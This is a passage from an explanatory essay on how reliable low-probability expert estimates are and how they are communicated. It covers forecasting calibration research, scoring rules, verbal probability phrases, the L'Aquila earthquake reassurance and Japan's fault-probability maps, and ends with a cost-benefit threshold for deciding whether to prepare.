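For reactors, the obvious second argument is the count of past accidents. Siu and colleagues consider it too coarse for regulating any particular plant, because of differences in design and later improvements. But they accept that it is independent of the fault trees, and that a large gap between the two should prompt analysts to re-examine how they build their models.

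## How often events judged almost impossible happen

Few rare disasters have a record as long as that of nuclear reactors. But researchers can pool expert forecasts on many subjects and see how often events judged nearly impossible happened. The result cannot be used to check a particular estimate, but it gives some idea of how far to trust low estimates in general.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about 20 years. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, reports that he gathered 82,361 probability estimates, and that 15% of the events experts declared impossible or nearly impossible happened. More than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. The forecasts came from 284 experts in fields like political science, economics and journalism, according to a review of *Superforecasting*,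 one of Tetlock's later books.

In the study Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts scored each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three scores had to add up to 10. The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but they barely beat a rule that gives every outcome a one-third chance. Experts with more years of experience did no better than the rest, and neither did those forecasting in their own field.

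On this scale, an expert who thinks an outcome has a 4% chance must choose between 0 and 1 out of 10, and will probably choose 0. A zero can therefore mean anything from impossible to a chance of about 5%. Even if every zero meant a chance close to 5%, well-calibrated experts would have been wrong only about 5% of the time, so 15% is at least three times too many. That is a serious failure, but we learn little from it about estimates like one in a million, because experts recorded both those and 4% forecasts as zero, and nobody can separate them.

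The questions were also about ordinary politics and economics, where each outcome could realistically have happened. Experts can look much better on other questions, as Tetlock found when he returned to some long-range forecasts from the same project. He has also complained that reviewers eager to expose false expertise exaggerated how badly the experts did.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Engineers and scientists often give a range for an unknown quantity instead of a probability for an event. If an expert gives a 90% range, the true value should fall outside it 10% of the time, usually 5% at each end, so each end of the range also implies a low probability estimate.

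*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the largest collection of such ranges. The collection contains about 67,000 judgements by 521 experts on 45 panels, covering subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes, dams and share options. For each quantity, the experts usually gave three values, which they thought the truth had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. To score the experts, the analysts included some seed questions, whose answers they already knew or would soon learn.

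Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, reanalysed roughly 5,000 of the 90% ranges for which the true values had become known. They found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions in the same study. Some of the differences between questions were probably due to luck in how the true values turned out.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it typically does so only about half the time. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the true values than novices' ranges but were also narrower, so the experts missed as often as the novices. Both groups had expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

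Wider ranges appear to exceed their intended miss rate by a larger factor. A 90% range that misses half the time misses five times as often as it should. In studies of 98% ranges, which should miss only 2% of true values, people's ranges have typically missed 20–45%, or 10 to 22 times as many as they should. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies with different questions, but it suggests that the factor grows as the stated probability shrinks. It would be optimistic to assume that it stops growing below 2%.

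Physicists make the same argument error about their own instruments, where later measurements can expose it. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements of fundamental constants and found that the uncertainties physicists reported were consistently too small compared with the actual errors. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but not the error from a fault in the apparatus or method that shifts every reading in the same direction. Physicists have to judge how large that error might be, and the paper compares their record to the overconfidence that psychologists find in other people.

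After many apparent discoveries failed to hold up, particle physicists adopted a rule that a result must lie at least five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts before they claim a discovery. If the existing theory is correct, the calculated probability of a result that extreme is about 1 in 3.5 million. This standard would seem excessive if such probabilities were reliable, but it makes more sense as an allowance for errors that the calculation leaves out.

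### Good calibration, and errors in the other direction

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service are well calibrated, with little or no overconfidence. All of them get regular feedback. A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and can compare hundreds of such forecasts with the results in a few years. An engineer who estimates the chance of a reactor meltdown may never see one, and so may have too few results to check the estimate against.

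Feedback and selection also improve forecasts on political questions. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, as The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* describes. The tournament's questions included whether a member state would leave the European Union by a given date. The project selected superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, from thousands of volunteers.

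In research on short-range forecasts, choosing superforecasters improved accuracy by 25–40% and training forecasters improved it by 8–12%, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023).

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. A later study compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2022. The forecasters had overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though specialists did so less than non-specialists. They had underestimated border changes, clearly so for the 5-year forecasts, and specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than non-specialists.

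Nuclear specialists gave a chance below 50% in 792 forecasts, and the event happened in only 18 of them (2%). For specialists on borders, it happened in 96 of 1,066 (9%). Both rates are below the 15% for events that experts in the main study had called nearly impossible, even though the specialists' forecasts included chances as high as 40%. The questions probably explain the difference. The list of possible nuclear powers included Sweden and Brazil, which forecasters could dismiss with little risk of being wrong. The 15% from the main study is therefore not a fixed error rate for experts who say "almost impossible".

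Overestimates can also come from carelessness, because an estimate near zero can be too high by far more than it can be too low. Suppose that 99 forecasters give an event a 0.1% chance and one misreads the question and answers 50%. The average is then about 0.6%, six times what the other 99 said. The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is still 0.1%. Researchers therefore often report medians when asking about rare events, although a median also hides the views of a well-informed minority that sees real danger.

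The length of the period is another source of error. If the chance of an event is 1% a year, independently each year, the chance over a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

Someone who thinks of 1% as negligible may give much the same answer for a century. Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by too little. Most of those who gave at least a 10% chance over 5 years gave lower figures for 10 and 25 years than their 5-year estimate implied. Another possible explanation is that the forecasters expected the yearly risk to change, but Tetlock and colleagues don't think this fits the years in question.

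### How many forecasts a check needs

A researcher testing whether events given a chance of 1 in 1,000 happen that often would need about 3,000 comparable forecasts to expect even three events. Three events in 3,000 forecasts would still be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

If no event occurs, the upper limit of about 3/*n* applies to forecasts just as it does to reactors. It comes from setting the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials, at a true rate *p*, to 5%:

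(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an expert has called 300 different events nearly impossible and none of them has happened, we can conclude only that such events happen less than about 1% of the time.

Tetlock's collection of 82,361 forecasts would have been too small to test very low estimates. Even if each forecast had accurately given a separate event a one-in-a-million chance, there would have been only an 8% chance of seeing any of those events happen. The forecasts also weren't all about separate events. If thirty experts said that a government would survive the year and it fell, that one event would account for all thirty mistakes.

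It is much easier to show that experts are badly overconfident than to show that their estimates are accurate. Suppose that events given a 1 in 1,000 chance actually happen 1 time in 100. A researcher who checked 300 such forecasts would expect to find three events, and if the stated probabilities were correct, the chance of finding three or more would be about 0.4%. A few hundred forecasts can therefore be enough to detect a tenfold error. But if none of the 300 events happened, that would be poor evidence that the forecasts were accurate, and for one-off disasters even 300 comparable forecasts are hard to find.

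### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

Researchers usually grade forecasters with a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The most common is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happened and −ln(1 − *f*) if it didn't. Lower scores are better under both rules, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest estimate. The two rules treat rare events very differently, as the table shows for forecasts of 1% and 0.01%.

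| Penalty | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if the event happens | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Brier, if it does not | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Logarithmic, if the event happens | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Logarithmic, if it does not | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average Brier, if the true chance is 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| Average logarithmic, if the true chance is 1% | 0.056 | 0.092 |

A forecaster who says 0.01% when the true chance is 1% is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Their average Brier score is only about 1% worse than if they had said 1%, a difference nobody would notice in a real tournament, while their average logarithmic score is about 65% worse. Forecasters who want a good Brier score therefore have little reason to think hard about whether a small probability should be even smaller.

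Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes for this reason. But under that score, a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. In their data, 65% of forecasts were zero, partly because they had told people to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%. To avoid infinite penalties, they treated every zero as 1%, so someone who meant one in a million got the same logarithmic score as someone who meant 1%.

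A better scoring rule also can't make up for a lack of events. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.01% for each gets a better score under either rule than one who correctly said 1%.

In 1997 the specialists in nuclear proliferation gave nuclear war an average chance of 11% within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave it 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a war in the first ten years would have reversed the ranking. The specialists had given a war in that period a 5% chance and the others 13%, so the specialists would have had the worse logarithmic score, 3.21 against 2.63. The peaceful outcome is some evidence for the lower estimates, but even if the true risk had been 5% every year, there was a 28% chance of getting through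 25 years without a war.

### Asking for percentages or odds

All of this assumes that people have a probability in mind and that the researcher only has to record it. Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock also works, make this doubtful for very small probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an FRI tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither group changed its mind much.

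Alongside the tournament, FRI asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI first gave examples of low-probability events and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million. This was 750,000 times lower, a far wider gap than the one between NASA's engineers and managers.

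A few careless answers can't explain the change, because they would hardly move a median. Part of the explanation may be how people write numbers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, note that surveys have traditionally asked for a number between 0% and 100%. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't give anything between 0 and 1%, and 1 in 15 million written as a percentage is 0.0000067%. When people answer in odds, 1 in a million is as easy to write as 1 in a hundred.

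FRI introduced the odds format and the examples together, and the examples may have led people to give very small numbers. There is no good reason to assume that the answers in odds show what people really believed. Many of them had probably never thought about the question and had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, which they expressed on whatever scale they were given.

It is less clear how much the choice between percentages and odds affects experts. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but noted that if a change of format lowered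 the experts' estimates by a factor of ten thousand, the effect would be far smaller than it was for the public and would still transform the risk assessment. An experiment that randomly assigned experts to percentages or odds could settle this, preferably with the same examples in both versions.

### What weighting and training can improve

Organisations that rely on several experts have to combine their answers. The simplest method is to give everyone equal weight. Cooke's method, performance weighting, gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. Each expert's weight is the product of a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

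Cooke and Goossens compared the weighted combination with equal weighting and with the best single expert in each of the 45 panels. The weighted combination beat both in 27 panels, and in another 15 it gave all the weight to the best expert. Equal weighting did best in one panel, and the best expert beat both combinations in the remaining two.

These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Cooke and Goossens chose the weights and measured performance on the same seed questions. They acknowledge that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to build them. One study of office rents allows a partial check, because the investment firm's actual rents became known a year later. Over all 31 quantities, including the 16 original seed questions, performance weighting had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weighting.

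Researchers disagree about how much of an expert's score reflects lasting skill. Lin and Bier concluded that experts differed enough to justify unequal weights. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, used a different measure of calibration and found that experts varied less than questions did. They doubted that choosing experts by their answers to seed questions would help much. The disagreement is harder to resolve because about half of Cooke's panels scored their experts on ten or fewer questions. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss four true values, two at each end, still gets a calibration score of about 0.10, which is higher than the best single expert's score in several panels.

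Another approach is to correct the experts' answers afterwards. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a statistical model that adjusts ranges that tend to be too narrow. This is sensible when there are past answers to learn from, but a record of 90% ranges can only show how to correct 90% ranges. To extend the correction to one-in-a-million estimates, an analyst would have to assume how the error grows as the probability falls, which is the same problem as extending a curve beyond the data.

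Cooke's evidence therefore does not cover probabilities below 5%, the lowest for which the experts gave values. Two experts who agree on the 5% value get the same calibration score even if one thinks a dam failure ten times worse is impossible and the other gives it a 1% chance. The information score is also insensitive to the extremes. Cooke and Goossens count this as an advantage, and it is one for their purpose, but it means that a high weight does not show how well an expert judges the worst cases.

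The evidence on training and superforecasters covers slightly lower probabilities, perhaps down to around 1%. The IARPA tournaments included about 500 questions. Even a forecaster who gave a 1% chance to a hundred of them would expect only one of those events to happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

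Below that level, trusting an expert's number means assuming that skill on common events carries over to rare ones. Cooke and Goossens treat a similar assumption as key, that a seed question is relevant to the quantity the client wants to know. The seed questions were clearly relevant when that quantity was rents in the same cities a year later. For a disaster that has never happened, a good record on everyday failures is still a reason to prefer one expert to another, but it doesn't show whether that expert's "one in a million" should have been one in ten thousand.

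## How low estimates are worded and understood

The people who must act on an expert's judgement often receive it as a short phrase, such as "unlikely" or "a small chance". They infer from the phrase how likely the event is, and they also decide how far to trust the expert. They can get either of these wrong even when the expert's judgement was sound.

### How people read "unlikely"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate saying that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds that meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the planning head, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other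 members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary. "Almost certainly not" would mean a chance of about 7%, and "unlikely" would mean about 25%, so an estimate that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane would mean there was about a one in four chance that he would. Kent wanted to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could judge, hoping that it would prompt readers to make contingency plans. He admitted that analysts would weaken its effect if they used it too often. Some colleagues laughed at the scheme and others argued that it gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to make it official.

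For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to match phrases such as "serious possibility" and "unlikely" to probabilities in steps of ten percentage points. Only about half of the answers for "serious possibility" fell within 10 points of the most common one. Respondents agreed more on "unlikely". The most common answer in both groups was 20%, and about 80% of people were within 10 points of it.

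People roughly agree on what "unlikely" means when asked for a number, but experts also use the word for probabilities far below 20%, which is a problem when they describe rare disasters. The official scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as anything below 33%, and its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", as anything below 1%. Probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million therefore get the same words. The same is probably true of the verbal scales that some AI developers use to rate risks.

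Listeners don't distinguish finely between probabilities. Adam Kucharski's *CAPphrase* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned percentages to 19 phrases. More than half of the percentages were multiples of ten, as he reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Someone who thinks in multiples of ten has no option between 0% and 10%, where estimates of most rare disasters lie. The same rounding may have inflated the percentages in the surveys about human extinction.

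### What the word suggests

A phrase also draws attention either to the chance that an event will happen or to the chance that it won't. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared four phrases in an experiment with 301 people in Britain (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). Participants estimated the probability each phrase conveyed and chose a reason to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…". They also looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and picked an amount the phrase would describe.

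| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Picked a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The probabilities hardly differ, and "unlikely" has the highest. Yet most people applied "unlikely" to a rise that none of the models had projected. In a second experiment, 60% applied "unlikely" to such a rise, and 11% applied "a small possibility" to one. People who had read the graph correctly were as likely to do this as those who had made mistakes. People seem to know that "unlikely" means about 20%, but also to use it for things they don't expect to happen at all.

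Juanchich and colleagues also found that participants more often thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists. This could matter for preparation, because a warning that seems disputed is easier to ignore. The evidence on how people would respond is more mixed. In an earlier computer game that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". But in one of their own experiments, the wording did not affect how concerned people felt about a projected warming of 3°C.

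People interpret probability phrases more accurately when the number appears beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several formats with 924 people, using the official scale of the American intelligence agencies. When the numbers followed the phrase in brackets, people's interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Putting the numbers in a table that opened with a click, or in a note that appeared under the cursor, made no substantial difference. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* similarly concludes, from research on the IPCC scale, that a conversion table reduces the confusion only slightly. The same research found that people read low-probability phrases as higher than their official meaning, which is the opposite error from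 treating them as zero.

### Trust in the adviser

People tend to prefer advisers who sound sure. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed participants the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one who gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, cite research in which people also trusted precise forecasts more than vague ones, even though a precise forecast is less likely to contain the true value. An expert who says "one in a million" may therefore seem more competent than one who says "somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten million", even if the second answer is better.

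Jenkins and colleagues then tested how this trust changes when the expert appears to have been wrong. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel a certain distance. The forecast described this as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)", depending on the group. The lava then went that far. All the volcanologists lost credibility, but the one who had said "unlikely" lost the most and the one who had given only the number lost the least. Adding the number after the word helped little. In a second experiment, about floods and forest fires, experts who gave numbers again lost less credibility, and it made no difference whether they said 20% or 10–30%.

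None of these forecasts was wrong, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. "Unlikely" probably reduces trust more because it has already led people to expect that nothing will happen. However, the format had no effect on whether participants would evacuate the next time, and in the later experiments it had no overall effect on what they would pay for insurance. People who report less trust in an expert on a questionnaire may still heed the expert's next warning.

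Using a number protects an expert's credibility when an unlikely event occurs. But Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when the event did not occur, an adviser who had used a word was seen as more credible than one who had used a number.

If a disaster's true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, an adviser who calls it unlikely will look right in 999 years out of 1,000, on average, and may well retire before it happens. Missing a disaster could damage the adviser's credibility much more than a false alarm would, but an adviser who thinks mainly about reputation still has some reason to call a rare disaster unlikely.

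### Treating small risks as zero, or exaggerating them

People who are given an exact probability may not act in proportion to it. Paul Slovic and colleagues (1977) offered people insurance in laboratory gambles, some with a high chance of a small loss and others with a low chance of a large one. The average loss and the price of insurance were the same in both cases. People bought more insurance against the likely small losses, although someone who dislikes risk should prefer to insure against the unlikely large ones. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people have a threshold of concern and don't worry about probabilities below it.

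Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) studied how people bid for insurance in auctions. When a loss was fairly likely, most bids were close to the expected loss. When its chance was only 1%, some people bid nothing or almost nothing, while others bid several times the expected loss. An average would have described neither group. If half the bidders offer nothing and half offer four times the expected loss, the average bid is twice the expected loss. The group then looks moderately cautious, even though half of its members have no protection.

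This split may explain why other experiments disagree. Susan Laury and colleagues (2009) used substantial real losses and found that people bought more insurance as the loss became rarer, the reverse of what Slovic and colleagues had found. If some people ignore a small risk and others exaggerate it, slight changes in the stakes or the presentation could change how many people do each. Telling officials that the public always neglects small risks, or always panics about them, would then be a mistake.

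How people learned about the risk also matters. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared people who read the probabilities of a gamble with people who learned them by trying out its results on a computer. Those who read the probabilities chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who learned from trials chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Part of the reason is that people usually tried each option only a few times, and someone who tries an option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability.

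Residents of a flood plain also learn about floods from experience. If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, someone who has lived there for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having seen one. Residents who haven't seen a flood weigh a hydrologist's 1% estimate against those 20 years without one.

### The choice of period

The same risk can also look negligible or serious depending on the period the estimate covers. A 1% yearly chance of a flood means about a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage, and 63% over a century. The yearly figure is more useful to someone renting for a year, and the 30-year figure to someone buying the house.

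Slovic and colleagues used this in a later study of seat belts, when many Americans still didn't wear them. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, those chances rise to about 1% and 33%. People who saw the lifetime figures were more likely to say they would wear a belt. Because people don't always do what they say they will, this is better evidence of how they perceived the risk than of how they later behaved.

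Almost any risk looks alarming when its probability is given over a long enough period, so a long period isn't automatically the honest choice. A sensible rule is to match the period to the decision, such as the life of a building when designing its foundations or the coming week when deciding whether to evacuate.

### When exaggerating a small risk makes sense

When people act as if rare events were more likely than their stated probability, behavioural economists call this *probability weighting* and usually treat it as a mistake. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *What are we weighting for?*, that decision makers often know less than the economist observing them, and that it is reasonable to allow for this. They work in ergodicity economics, which studies what happens to one person over time rather than the average across many people.

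If an event happens in 0.1% of cases, someone who has seen 100 cases has almost certainly seen it once or not at all, and would estimate its probability as either 1% or 0. Someone who counts an event *n* times should expect an error of about √*n* in the count. In 100 cases, an event seen 50 times therefore has an estimated probability of 50%, give or take 7 percentage points, and an event seen once has an estimated probability of 1%, give or take 1 point. A cautious person who adds the error to each estimate gets 57% and 2%, which raises the estimate for the common event by about a seventh and doubles the estimate for the rare one. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 then pushes the common events below their original values and leaves the rare ones above theirs, a pattern that economists had called a bias.

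Their model fits the experimental data about as well as the standard formula for probability weighting, so the data can't show which explanation is right. The model is also less useful for a disaster that has never happened, because when the count is zero, their formula gives an expected error of zero and the cautious person adds nothing to the estimate. The upper limit of 3/*n* for unseen events is a better guide, since after 100 cases without the event it still allows for a probability of up to 3%.

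Peters and colleagues also argue that losses compound. Suppose someone has a 1% chance each year of losing 90% of everything they own. The average loss is 0.9% of their wealth a year. But over many such years, their wealth would shrink by about 2.3% a year, because each loss leaves much less to rebuild from. It would therefore be sensible to pay up to 2.3% of their wealth a year for full insurance. An observer who looked only at the average loss would infer from that payment that the person thought the risk was about 2.5% rather than 1%.

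Peters and colleagues end with a column that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and behavioural economist who had overseen federal regulation under President Obama, wrote for Bloomberg on 28 February 2020. In the column, titled "The Cognitive Bias That Makes Us Panic About Coronavirus", he attributed much of the public's concern to a tendency to neglect how low the probability was. Many readers replied that taking precautions seemed quite reasonable, and a month later the United States had a major outbreak.

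The column is a good example of a confident dismissal because it blamed the public for the gap between their fear and a low estimate. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger that February, and the virus was already spreading in several countries. One case chosen afterwards can't show that frightened people are usually right. Peters and colleagues claim only that when the public and an expert disagree about a small probability, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is mistaken.

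### The reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months when one of magnitude 4.1 struck on 30 March 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that seismologists consider unreliable. The next day, Italy's civil protection department held a meeting in the city of its expert commission on major risks.

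Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, had described the meeting as a media operation in a telephone call that investigators happened to be recording. He said the experts would explain that a hundred small tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake. This theory is wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a hundred of the smaller ones would release less than 4% as much.

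The minutes of the meeting are worded more cautiously, but the participants signed them only after the disaster. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, who headed the national geophysics institute, said that an earthquake like the one that devastated the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be absolutely ruled out.

The public heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy. He told a television reporter that the scientific community had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily discharging energy. When the reporter suggested that everyone should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. He gave the interview before the commission's meeting, but viewers could easily take it as the commission's conclusion.

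A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 in the morning on 6 April, a few hours after two weaker shocks, and killed 309 people. Many local families customarily spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but relatives of some victims later testified that their families had stayed inside this time because of the official reassurance.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, arguing that they had assessed the risk superficially and given people false comfort. Thousands of scientists protested, wrongly, that the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, accepted the prosecution's argument and sentenced all seven to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis for only some of the deaths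 and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015.

Boschi's estimate was defensible. Statistical models put the chance of a large earthquake that week below 1%, even after the tremors had raised it far above its usual level. The serious error was turning "unlikely, but we cannot rule it out" into "no danger" and supporting that with a false theory. The number of people who died as a result is less certain, because the witnesses were grieving and recalled their reasons after they knew what had happened. But the courts examined each death and found the evidence convincing for some. Staying outside for a night would also have been a small burden, so even a chance well below 1% could have justified it.

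### Japan's published fault probabilities

Japan's government has tried to avoid vague reassurance by publishing numbers. After an earthquake devastated Kobe in 1995, the government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which estimates the chance that each major fault will cause a large earthquake within 30 years.

The estimate for the part of the Futagawa fault near the city of Kumamoto was between almost 0 and 0.9%. In April 2016 the fault caused a magnitude 7.3 earthquake, two days after a magnitude 6.5 earthquake nearby. The earthquakes killed about 50 people directly, and more than 200 others died later from illness and strain.

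The headquarters had classed this fault's probability as "somewhat high" because most inland faults move only once in thousands of years. If a fault moves every 10,000 years on average, its chance of moving in a given 30-year period averages 0.3%. Even when such a fault is overdue, the published figure rarely exceeds a few percent. The headquarters estimated that the fault that devastated Kobe had a 30-year probability of 0.02–8% just before it moved. Residents who saw "0.9%" could not easily have known that this was somewhat high for an inland fault, especially when the government was giving a probability of about 70% for a huge earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast.

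There are also many faults, and if 100 of them each have a 0.5% chance of causing a large earthquake within 30 years, the chance that at least one will is about 39%. A country can therefore expect large earthquakes regularly in places where the estimated chance was low, even if every estimate was correct.

Japanese newspapers reported after 2016 that Kumamoto prefecture had advertised itself to companies as a place with little earthquake risk. It is hard to know how much the national probabilities contributed to this claim, because the prefecture's quiet recent history would have supported it anyway. The headquarters evidently thought the probabilities were part of the problem. Later in 2016 it began to rank faults as S (a 30-year chance of at least 3%), A (0.1–3%), Z (below 0.1%) or X (unknown), and to stress that a low rank did not mean a place was safe.

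A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024 and killed more than 200 people. The national hazard map had given much of the peninsula a 0.1–3% chance of very strong shaking within 30 years. Ishikawa prefecture, which includes Noto, was still using an earthquake scenario from the late 1990s, in which a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off the peninsula killed seven people.

The record doesn't clearly show that the low figure on the map was why the prefecture kept its old scenario. The prefecture had already assumed a larger offshore earthquake when it updated its tsunami plans in 2012. It left the scenario for shaking unrevised while it waited for the national government to assess the faults under the sea. The headquarters had not yet published a probability for the ones that moved, so officials in Ishikawa had no estimate for those faults to misread.

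## How an estimate becomes a decision to prepare or not

Even someone who understands an estimate perfectly still has to weigh the probability and size of the loss against the cost of protection. A 1% risk of a small loss may not justify expensive protection, but a far smaller risk of an enormous loss may be worth acting on if protection is cheap.

### The action threshold

Let *C* be the yearly cost of preparing for a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause if nobody had prepared, and *e* the share of that loss that preparation would avoid. If the disaster has a probability *p* of happening in any year, preparation saves *p* × *e* × *L* a year on average. It is worth paying for when this saving exceeds the cost, which means when

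*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose that protection against some disaster would cost £10 million a year and would avoid 80% of a £20 billion loss. The threshold is then

£10 million / (0.8 × £20 billion) = 1/1,600 a year.

If experts put the probability at 1 in 100,000 a year, the protection saves only £160,000 a year on average, so by this rule the country should not buy it.

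That estimate makes no allowance for argument error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the experts' argument is flawed, and that the yearly risk would be 2% if it were. The full probability is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00101,

or about 1 in 990. The protection now saves about £16 million a year, so the country should buy it.

This reversal depends on the chance of a flaw and the yearly risk given a flaw, and nobody can measure either well. The chance of a flaw has to be above about 3%. If the yearly risk given a flaw is 1% rather than 2%, the total falls to about 1 in 2,000 and the protection is again not worth buying. A yearly risk of 2% would also be hard to believe for a disaster that had not happened in 150 years, because a gap that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The reversal is therefore most realistic for new technologies and other hazards with a short record.

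By this calculation, refining the experts' figure would hardly change the total. But a review that established for certain whether their argument was sound would be worth more than £9 million in its first year, because there is a 95% chance it would show that the country didn't need the protection.

The rule has limits even when the numbers are good. It treats one loss of £20 billion as equal to 2,000 losses of £10 million, although a country or company that a single loss would cripple has reason to pay more than the average loss to prevent it. The rule also requires someone to put a money value on deaths. Preparation can also cause harms that are easy to leave out of *C*, such as the loss of trust in officials after a false alarm.

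### Cut-offs, design standards and risk matrices

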